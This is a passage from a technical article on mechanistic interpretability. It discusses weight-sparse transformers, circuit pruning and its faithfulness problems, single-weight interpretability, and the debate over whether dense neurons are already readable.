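All these sizes were measured by replacing deleted nodes with their average values. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires the circuit to keep working when an irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary training text. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy in early experiments. Causal scrubbing also requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and the circuits meet this condition for only some tasks.

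Gao and colleagues still think that little is lost by using averages. Critics have objected that a network with many nodes frozen at their averages may be in a state that never occurs in normal use. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and that an abnormal state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation tends to make circuits look larger than they are, and the score is unlikely to exaggerate how interpretable a model is. Another objection is that averaging removes variation the model may need for the task, which Gao and colleagues answer in part with the necessity test.

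Pruning searches a vast number of combinations of frozen nodes for ones with low task loss, so it can find the rare cases in which an abnormal state helps. The reply about abnormal states relies on averages, which would be convincing if the frozen nodes were picked at random. Experiments are needed to show how often pruning finds these rare cases.

### Sparser, larger and longer-trained models

With the total number of weights fixed, forcing more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also made the models wider without adding layers. At any given loss, the wider models had smaller circuits. When they held the number of nonzero weights fixed and increased only the total, both the loss and the circuit sizes fell.

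It may seem odd that adding zeros helps. Each added zero is a place where a connection could have gone, so a wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and fewer of them per neuron. Gao and colleagues express this in bits. With L₀ nonzero weights among N in total, saying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of

L₀ log N bits.

The exact number is log₂ C(N, L₀), the formula used earlier for naming the edges of a circuit. For an invented model with one million nonzero weights, it gives:

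| Total weights | Share that is nonzero | Bits to say which weights are nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 8.1 million |
| 400 million | 1 in 400 | 10.1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 million |

Quadrupling the total number of weights adds about two bits to the description of each nonzero weight. If the value of each weight takes another 8 bits, going from 100 million to 400 million weights lengthens the description of the network by about an eighth. So the larger model has circuits with fewer edges, but the whole network takes more bits to describe.

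Whether the circuits also have shorter descriptions depends on what the recipient already has. If the recipient has a copy of the sparse network, each edge only has to be identified among the million nonzero weights, regardless of how many weights are zero. Without that copy, the zero weights are candidates too, so each edge takes more bits to identify, as in the earlier nine-edge example.

The minimum description length principle would still favour the larger model if its predictions were even slightly better. Over 35 billion tokens of training text, an improvement of 0.0001 bits per token saves 3.5 million bits, more than the 2 million extra bits needed to describe the larger model's wiring. This is a reason to prefer the larger model as an account of the text, but it has no direct bearing on whether a person can follow the model's circuits.

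Longer training, by contrast, improves pretraining loss but generally makes circuits larger, and Gao and colleagues found no overall gain in the trade-off between the two. A model with lower loss therefore doesn't necessarily have simpler circuits, so comparisons of circuit size should report each model's loss and how much text it was trained on.

Gao and colleagues also used a measure that sometimes ranks models differently from circuit size. They forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and checked how much the task loss rose. If it barely rises, an explanation only has to cover when each node is on, not how strongly. The loss rose less in models with more weights in total, which also had smaller circuits. But it also rose less when more of those weights were nonzero, which makes circuits larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a model with fewer edges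 per task can have nodes that are harder to describe.

Width and sparsity trade off in a similar way when only the activations are sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and allowed only K neurons per MLP to be active at once. Across 35 models, the pretraining loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

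where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the MLP about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiments also help with a problem in Gao and colleagues' comparison. A weight-sparse model needs many more weights in total than a dense model to reach the same loss, and the extra width might make it easier to interpret even without sparsity. They had a language model describe when a neuron is active and then use the description to sort new examples, where guessing would get 50% right. It got 60.5% right for neurons in a dense model with the same loss as their sparse one, 66.7% for a dense model with the same width, and 86.6% for the sparse model. Width accounted for about 6 percentage points of the gain and sparsity for about 20, though the experiment concerned single neurons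 and sparse activations.

They extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. For 14 of these, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons kept the right word's probability at at least 95% of its original value, and the median was 12 neurons. These are counts of neurons for single predictions, so they can't be compared with Gao and colleagues' counts of edges for whole tasks.

### The cost of sparse training and some cheaper routes

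Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. Much of this is due to hardware. Modern graphics processors get most of their speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models can't use them efficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered rather than in solid blocks. When fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, the slower general-purpose units become the better choice.

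During training, the algorithm also has to compute an adjustment for every weight to determine which ones stay nonzero, so most of the zeros don't reduce computation at that stage. Many neurons stop activating altogether, which wastes more computation. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not make these models as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes up space on the chip. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to use what they find as a guide to larger dense models.

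Besides needing a lot of compute, weight-sparse transformers are hard to scale up. When Gao and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, their abstract still called it a challenge to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists both the size limit and the high compute requirement as open problems.

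One way to avoid training a sparse model from scratch is to make a trained dense model sparse, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. For comparison, they also trained a sparse model from scratch, but without activation sparsity. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights, about a third as many as GPT-2's dense matrices. That is much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, so the results don't show how the two approaches would compare at that extreme.

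*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a procedure that makes only the attention patterns of a trained transformer sparse, so that each token attends to fewer other tokens. The procedure preserves the original pretraining loss and leaves most of the weights dense. It is still unknown whether applying the same pressure during training would produce simpler circuits.

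### Bridges to dense models

For existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with each sparse layer corresponding to a dense layer. They connect the two models with bridges, one before each attention module and one before each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. A bridge is therefore similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the activations of a second working model.

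The training objective includes three extra terms to align the sparse model with the dense one. The first penalises bridges for inaccurate translations. The second runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activations, runs the remaining layers of the sparse model, and penalises any difference from the dense model's predictions. The third starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense modules would give the same predictions. A four-layer model has eight modules, which allow 256 mixtures, and Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch from one model to the other once.

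The researchers tested the bridges by editing the dense model. For the string-closing task, they pruned the sparse model and chose a channel in its circuit that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the model a string that opened with a double quote and computed how the channel's activation would have differed with a single quote. The bridge translated this difference into a change to the dense model's activations. As they increased the strength of this change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

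A second test used a task in which a colon should follow `while True` and a new line should follow `return True`. Editing one channel again moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less steeply.

Both results come from hand-picked channels and a single four-layer dense model. They show that a node in the sparse circuit can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model connects these parts in the same way. The number of edges in the sparse circuit therefore does not measure the number in the dense model's circuit.

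Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share many of their circuits. One piece of evidence is that the same tokens tend to be easy or hard to predict for both kinds of model, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. That could also happen if sparse and dense models used different circuits to reach similar predictions.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined the circuits themselves, in models without bridges. They trained transformers with 416 million weights, ranging from fully dense to 90% zeros, to choose the next step in short logic proofs. Even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights, so these models are near or above the size at which Gao and colleagues had difficulty, though the task is far narrower than predicting Python code.

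Sheng and Fu compared a circuit from a dense model with one from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero, and the measured overlap depended on the method. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in the two circuits overlapped strongly, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them were included. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, and in some cases close to chance.

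## What people could read in the small circuits

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits from two of their sparse models by hand to test whether a person could follow them, which edge counts can't show. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the results are closer to a best case than to a fair sample of the 20 tasks. Each circuit took about one researcher-day, including time spent deleting nodes that pruning had kept even though they barely affected the task loss. The researchers also checked their descriptions with activation patching, copying a node's value from one prompt into a run on another to see whether the output changed as expected.

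### Closing a string, step by step

In this task a string opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. Each of these character pairs is a single token.

The computation starts at the opening quote, where two neurons in the first MLP respond. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who later studied these neurons, found that one fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes. Together, the neurons set two residual channels. Gao and colleagues call one a quote detector, because it is positive for either kind of quote, and the other a quote type classifier, because it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

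An attention head in a later layer then carries the answer to the end of the string. At the current position, the head computes a query, q. For that position and every earlier one, it also computes a key, k, and a value, v. Each of these is normally a list of numbers, but this circuit uses only one channel of each. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, and apart from a scaling constant the weight on position i is

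wᵢ = exp(q × kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q × kⱼ)

The quote detector supplies the attention head's key, and the type classifier supplies its value. The query is about the same positive number for every prompt. Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at the 19 other tokens. The query times the key is then 8 at the opening quote, and exp(8) is about 2,981, so the opening quote gets a weight of 2,981/3,000, or 99.4%. If the value is +1 at a double opening quote, −1 at a single one, and 0 everywhere else, the head adds about +0.99 or −0.99 to a residual channel that shifts the final scores towards one closing token or the other.

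The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. The following breakdown fits the description and both totals, but its split into rows is an inference.

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into it |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that the first MLP reads | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Detector and classifier channels, where the MLP writes them | 2 | 4 |
| The same two channels, where the head reads them | 2 | 0 |
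| Query, key and value | 3 | 2 |
| Channel that the head writes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Writing to a channel and reading from it count as separate nodes, but they have no edge between them because no weight connects them. If the query is a constant, it needs no edge either.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is really constant by fixing it at a single value throughout the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore preserves about 82% of what the query contributes, which is good for such a short description but incomplete.

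Gao and colleagues also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. In ordinary code, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. That channel is a hand-picked example, and some of the circuit's other nodes have less clear meanings on ordinary code. They are still confident that the model uses this circuit to close strings in the task, and a newcomer can follow the whole mechanism in a few minutes.

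### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

In the bracket task, the model should end a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Three residual channels mark each opening bracket, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it averages over all tokens with equal weight. The head writes the result to a channel that Gao and colleagues call the list depth.

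A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no signal. The head has an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that lets it put most of its weight on no token. If the depth is high enough, the head attends to the text and pushes the model towards `]]`; otherwise the sink absorbs the attention and the head does almost nothing.

Because the layer 2 head averages, the "depth" is really the share of tokens that are opening brackets. This suggests two ways to fool the model. The numbers below are invented, with the threshold at 0.075:

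| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched `[` | 2 | 22 | 0.091 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found that both tricks worked on the full model, with nothing ablated. On long lists, the model's mistakes closely followed the value of the depth channel. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

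This is the best evidence in the paper that a small circuit gave people real understanding. The researchers used the circuit to predict the whole model's errors on kinds of input they had not used to find it. But they did not compare themselves with people who had never seen the circuit, some of whom might also have guessed that long lists or stray brackets would cause trouble. The result for dense models shows that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. It is weaker evidence that dense models use the same mechanism, since a small model might lose track of a long list for other reasons.

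The published diagram has seven nodes and four edges, fewer than the model uses. The text describes three bracket-marking channels, but they seem to count as one in the edge total. Gao and colleagues also simplified the circuit by hand, deleting layer 3's attention and scaling up layer 2's output to compensate. In the unedited model, attention layer 3 also adds to the depth channel. One of its heads does nearly the same calculation as the head in layer 2, and another copies that head's result.

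They tested whether layer 3 was redundant by replacing its contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. Layer 3's contribution therefore mostly repeated layer 2's, but roughly a sixth of its effect was not redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, in which a network stores several concepts in overlapping sets of nodes.

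Merging repeated parts makes sense for a reader, who needs each calculation explained only once. But it means the four edges aren't comparable with counts taken directly from automatic pruning.

### Remembering a variable's type

The third circuit predicts whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable called `current`, which was initialized as either a set or an empty string. The token that shows the type, `set()` or `""`, comes just after the name. A head in layer 4 copies the name into that token's position, so the position holds both the variable's name and its type. When `current` appears again later, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query to find that position and copies the type from there.

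Gao and colleagues say only that they believe the model works this way, and they present the circuit as partly interpretable. The circuit uses seven attention channels across the two heads. Every prompt in this version of the task uses the same variable name, so these prompts alone can't show whether the label identifies `current` in particular or just marks a recent assignment. Prompts with two variables of different types would be a better test.

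### The edges that a reader has to ignore

All three explanations begin with a known task, which tells the researcher which edges to ignore. Someone who started from a node and wanted to know everything it does would have to trace all its connections. Gao and colleagues counted these for the parts they had described:

| Circuit | Parts described | Edges joining them to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without the task? |
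|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | They are optimistic |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the account | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The bracket account leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. As diagrammed, bracket counting is the smallest of the circuits, with four edges compared with nine for string closing, but its parts have by far the most connections to everything else. It would rank first for small size but probably last for how easily someone could find and understand it without knowing the task.

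Gao and colleagues accept that compact circuits for particular tasks do "not fully capture intuitive notions of interpretability". They think their manual analysis points to a stronger standard, which researchers could try to turn into a better measure. They also report that on more complex tasks, concepts are often spread across several nodes that also serve other functions.

### Nodes that carry more than yes or no

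The two-value test is one candidate for such a measure. It checks whether a circuit still works when each node can take only a low or a high value. The researchers choose the two values for each node by trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that does the least damage. They then train the model further, gradually turning each node's normal response into a step between its two values.

Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but tended to give worse results on this test. This may be because a model with few connections packs more information into each node, but Gao and colleagues' results are too noisy to establish that.

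The two-value test isn't a direct measure of understanding either. A node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so the head attends more to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues found both kinds of node understandable, although neither seems to fit two values. Their prediction about long lists depended on a node's strength, because the depth signal fades gradually as the list gets longer.

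### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim approached the sparse models from the other end. Instead of choosing a task, they asked how often a single MLP weight has a short rule for when it matters, using the test described earlier. The study's ICML 2026 abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, puts the share at 17–35% of nonzero weights in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. Those figures come from a single check on new text. Demanding reliable success across ten further samples gives much lower ones:

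| Model | Passed one check | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5% | 0.4% |

The stricter check widens the gap because many of the dense models' passes were luck. When the researchers changed the sample of text, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

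The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching among four language models changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the ranking of the four networks stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Because stronger models found more rules, a weight without a rule may be one that the language model failed to explain.

Most of the rules check the current token, for example whether it is a digit. That wasn't enough to describe a weight in the string-closing circuit that discourages the model from closing a string too early. When rules could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75, because a `"` can either open or close a string. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score was 0.83. Whether the weight counted as interpretable therefore depended on what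 the rules were allowed to use.

Single weights can also reveal detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. In the sparse story model, one neuron looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, 66 of which had effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, some raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, some lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. A few of these 20 failed the test on their own but seemed to fit with their neighbours. "Speech-verb detector" is a good summary of all 86 weights for some purposes but too crude for others.

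The study's rules describe when a weight matters, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that the rules don't show what the weight computes.

### The case that dense neurons were readable all along

If sparse training helps by giving each part of a network a clear job, the need for it depends on how muddled the parts of dense models are. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that those parts are much less muddled than most researchers believed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped spread the older view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

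His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. The unit is the neuron "pole", meaning the positive or negative side of a neuron, because a neuron can be strongly positive in some contexts and strongly negative in others. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, the researchers had missed what the inputs had in common. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes.

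He cautions that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". The second choice greatly affects description length. "Detects 'iy' and things that grew out of it" is short, but nobody could use it to predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself". A description that made this predictable would have to list the branches.

The size of the improvement is also hard to judge. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. According to the Hindustan Times, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, different standards or both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay on his blog, thezvi, thought it was a meaningful contribution but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly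 comparable.

Some people outside interpretability were far more excited than the specialists. A post quoted by Mowshowitz lists Leo Gao, lead researcher on the weight-sparse transformers, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata's standard for counting something as having a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still seemed to him to have more than one.

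Researchers can avoid the argument over definitions by testing whether a description predicts what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-authored, ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else.

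Predicting the neuron's value token by token is harder. When Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons and substituted values simulated from the descriptions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That figure applies to strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The judge was also a language model, so the study shows that the descriptions carry information, but not that people understand the network.

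### Readable parts can belong to a large circuit

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron in a dense model has one clear function, the model's circuits could still be far too large to follow. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, each with 3,200 weights. If just 1% of the neurons affected an answer, a reader would have to combine 3,072 descriptions. A single neuron has about 78 times as many edges as the four main parts of the string-closing circuit combined.

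Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John, so the neuron looks more confusing from its inputs than from its output.

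Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so the circuit for a fact was usually large. Most of the neurons in it were still readable, since they represented something related to the fact.

Small circuits can also be hard to interpret. Weight-sparse models have small circuits, but most of their nonzero weights failed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small has few nodes, but each may need its own study.

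Size still matters when the parts are readable, because errors in the descriptions add up. If each description had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be an 89% chance that all 12 in a small circuit were right, but only a 5% chance that all 300 in a larger one were. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a few errors may do little harm when many neurons support the same fact. But in the string-closing circuit, a reader who misunderstood the key would misunderstand the whole mechanism.

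Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that descriptions of individual neurons can miss what they do in combination. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with one that represents socks, and accurate descriptions of both neurons would not reveal this. The string-closing circuit has a harmless version of the same problem. Knowing that one neuron fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes doesn't explain how the model finds the opening quote again many tokens later. To understand that, a reader has to follow the edges into the attention head's key and value.

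## Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Following a circuit's edges explains a model only if the model uses those edges the same way the circuit does. Pruning doesn't check this, because it looks for a small set of nodes with a low task loss, and those nodes can reach a low loss by working differently from the full network. Jacob Drori found several such cases while repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The results appeared in 2026 as *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

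### Repeating the experiment on short stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were sparse, each with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, which was between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of its total. Drori did not match these numbers across models, and regrets it, so the size comparison is rough. Circuit size here means the number of nodes.

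| Task | Example | What comes next | Did sparse models have smaller circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" or "she", to match the name | Yes |
| Simplified indirect object identification | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "him" or "her", to match the first name | Yes |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | A question mark or a full stop | Only two of the three did, and by less |

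The circuits also looked readable. In the question task, one node receives positive contributions from words such as "why" and "do" and negative ones from pronouns, through an attention head that gives more weight to earlier words. The total is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which helps identify questions. Drori found problems when he compared the circuits with the full models.

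### Where the circuits and the models disagree

Drori tested pruning on a task with no sensible answer, keeping the pronoun prompts but changing the "correct" next word to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A model trained on stories has no reason to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted these targets with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95%. The real task needs only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so size carries some information. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and you can't tell from its size or its loss that the full model doesn't make these predictions.

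Part of the reason is that the answers in these tasks take so little information to specify. The prompts use ten names, so listing which of the two answers goes with each name takes 10 bits, and specifying the two answer words takes perhaps 25 more. Picking 30 nodes out of a hypothetical 10,000 takes 291 bits, and picking 10 takes 111. Even on the real task, the search has far more freedom than fitting the answers requires. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the answers the way the circuit does.

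A circuit for the real pronoun task left out one of the full model's attention patterns, in which a head attends from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of that head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. It still passes on information about the name because its only remaining value nodes respond to names. In a seven-token prompt, the name gets a seventh of the attention and the other six tokens contribute almost nothing. The full model couldn't work like this, since its other value nodes would mix in information about every word. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model never singles out the name.

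Individual nodes also changed their behaviour after pruning:

| Task | The node in the circuit | The same node in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Indirect object | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

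The node in the first row may have changed less than it seems. If pruning removed an input that adds 1 on every name, a node that was 1 on male names and 0 on female names would become 0 and −1, and the difference between the genders would stay the same. The changes in the other two nodes are harder to explain away, because in the full model those nodes carry no information that could help with the task.

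Drori then ran circuits on a kind of prompt that had not been used in pruning. All the pruning prompts for the indirect object task had two names of opposite gender, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

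The score is the average probability of the correct pronoun, counting only "him" and "her". One of the full sparse models scored 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mainly match the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit met the loss target of 0.15 in 77 runs. Many of these circuits scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule.

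These circuits may have isolated a real but minor part of what the model does. The drop from 89% to 81% would fit a model that relies mostly on the first rule and slightly on the second. As a rough calculation, these probabilities correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and 1.45. If the rules' contributions simply add on opposite-gender prompts and subtract on same-gender ones, the first rule contributes 1.77 and the second 0.32. The second rule alone would give a probability of only 58%. The circuit needs log-odds of about 1.82 to meet the loss target, so it would have to amplify the second rule's influence nearly sixfold.

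### How deleting nodes can produce an answer

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave much smaller circuits in all but one combination of model and task, so Drori adopted it early, but later had doubts. With averages, the circuits for pronoun matching need about 100 nodes, but they may be more faithful to the model. A commenter on the post was surprised because they had generally found that averages give smaller circuits than zero does.

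This is surprising because zero ablation usually requires a circuit to do more. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments vary and states that "the ablation determines the task". Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages can preserve information that the task needs, as Wang and colleagues found with repeated names. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it.

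A circuit that works under one kind of ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) extracted circuits using substitute values from contrasting prompts, then tested some of them using averages instead. On the task of predicting parameter names in a function's documentation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper cautions that its edge counts apply only to the kind of ablation it used.

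Pruning can find an answer that the model doesn't compute by deleting parts whose effects cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two parts push the output in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, even though removing either one alone changes the output. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported seeing pruning produce results this way, and argued that with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result by selecting deletions that cancel in the right way.

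Pruning can also keep some nodes while deleting others that cancel their effect. Suppose a model has 1,000 nodes that each raise the log-odds of "when" over "is" by 0.1 after a female name and lower them by 0.1 after a male name. Another 1,000 nodes do the reverse, so the full model has no preference between the two words. If pruning keeps 30 nodes from the first group and deletes everything else, the log-odds after a female name are 3, which gives "when" a probability of 95% against "is". Each remaining node does what it did in the full model, but the circuit prefers "when" only because pruning removed the nodes that cancelled this effect.

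Layer normalisation can then strengthen a weak signal. This operation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each module reads it, and again before the model computes its final scores. Deleting nodes makes the residual stream smaller, as Drori confirmed by measuring it after the last layer, so normalisation scales up whatever remains. The effect is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose 20 nodes each push by 0.1 towards the right answer and pruning keeps four of them:

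| | Push towards the right answer | Size of the residual stream | Push divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Circuit with four of the 20 nodes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Same circuit, using the full model's size | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |

The circuit has a fifth of the original push but gives the right answer twice as strongly.

To remove this advantage, Drori ran the full model first, saved the number that each normalisation step divides by, and used the saved numbers in the pruned model. Circuits became much larger at any given loss, as the last row of the table suggests. Drori thinks freezing the normalisation this way is right in principle, but the effect on same-gender prompts was mixed. The circuits generalised better than before in the model with 3,072 residual channels and worse in the one with 1,024.

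The mixed result may be partly due to luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs. The benefit of freezing normalisation is also limited here, because both rules fit every prompt used for pruning. A circuit that follows the wrong rule can therefore meet the target without relying on normalisation.

### Is the pruning at fault, or the sparse training?

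Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. Drori argues that researchers who only try to lower circuit size and task loss will probably end up with "mechanistic explanations that look appealing but are actually misleading".

Evidence from work without pruning supports this division of blame. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights in a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained, and found short rules for far more of the sparse model's weights. The difference was clearest among weights with a large effect on the model's loss. In the two sparse models they studied, roughly a quarter of these weights had a rule that held reliably on new text. The dense models had hardly any weights with so large an effect. This is an advantage of sparse training, but it concerns single weights and does not show whether whole circuits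 are smaller.

The failures Drori found don't necessarily apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand. Those circuits came from mean ablation, and the bracket-counting circuit predicted the full model's mistakes on new kinds of prompt, which is the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But the 16-fold difference in edges is an average over 20 tasks, and Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand. Their check that the circuits are necessary would not reveal these problems, because deleting a node can ruin the full model's performance even if the node plays a different role there than in the circuit.

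It is hard to guess whether closing the loopholes would raise or lower the 16-fold figure, because pruning can exploit cancellation and normalisation in dense models as well as sparse ones. The gap would widen if dense models offer more opportunities for this and narrow if sparse models do.

One reader thought the worry was overstated. Drori had cited earlier studies that got good performance on image tasks by deleting parts of networks with random weights. The reader replied that anyone who searches through enough random scraps of metal will find a usable screw, and that this doesn't make it pointless to examine a screw. That is a fair defence of studying a circuit that the model uses, but the model doesn't use the nonsense circuit.

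Drori also wants someone to check attribution graphs, but expects them to be more faithful because the procedure for pruning them doesn't directly minimise the loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another way they can mislead, using a small logical model whose true circuit is known. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many later layers at once, so the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. In the earlier Dallas example, the graph could show "Dallas" leading straight to "Austin" even if the model first works out "Texas".

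### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

As a simple check of faithfulness, Drori found the 20 or so nodes whose removal hurt the task most and counted how many were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Drori doesn't fully trust this check, though, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no apparent meaning. They may just keep the model's activations in their usual range, and a reader might reasonably want to leave them out of the circuit.

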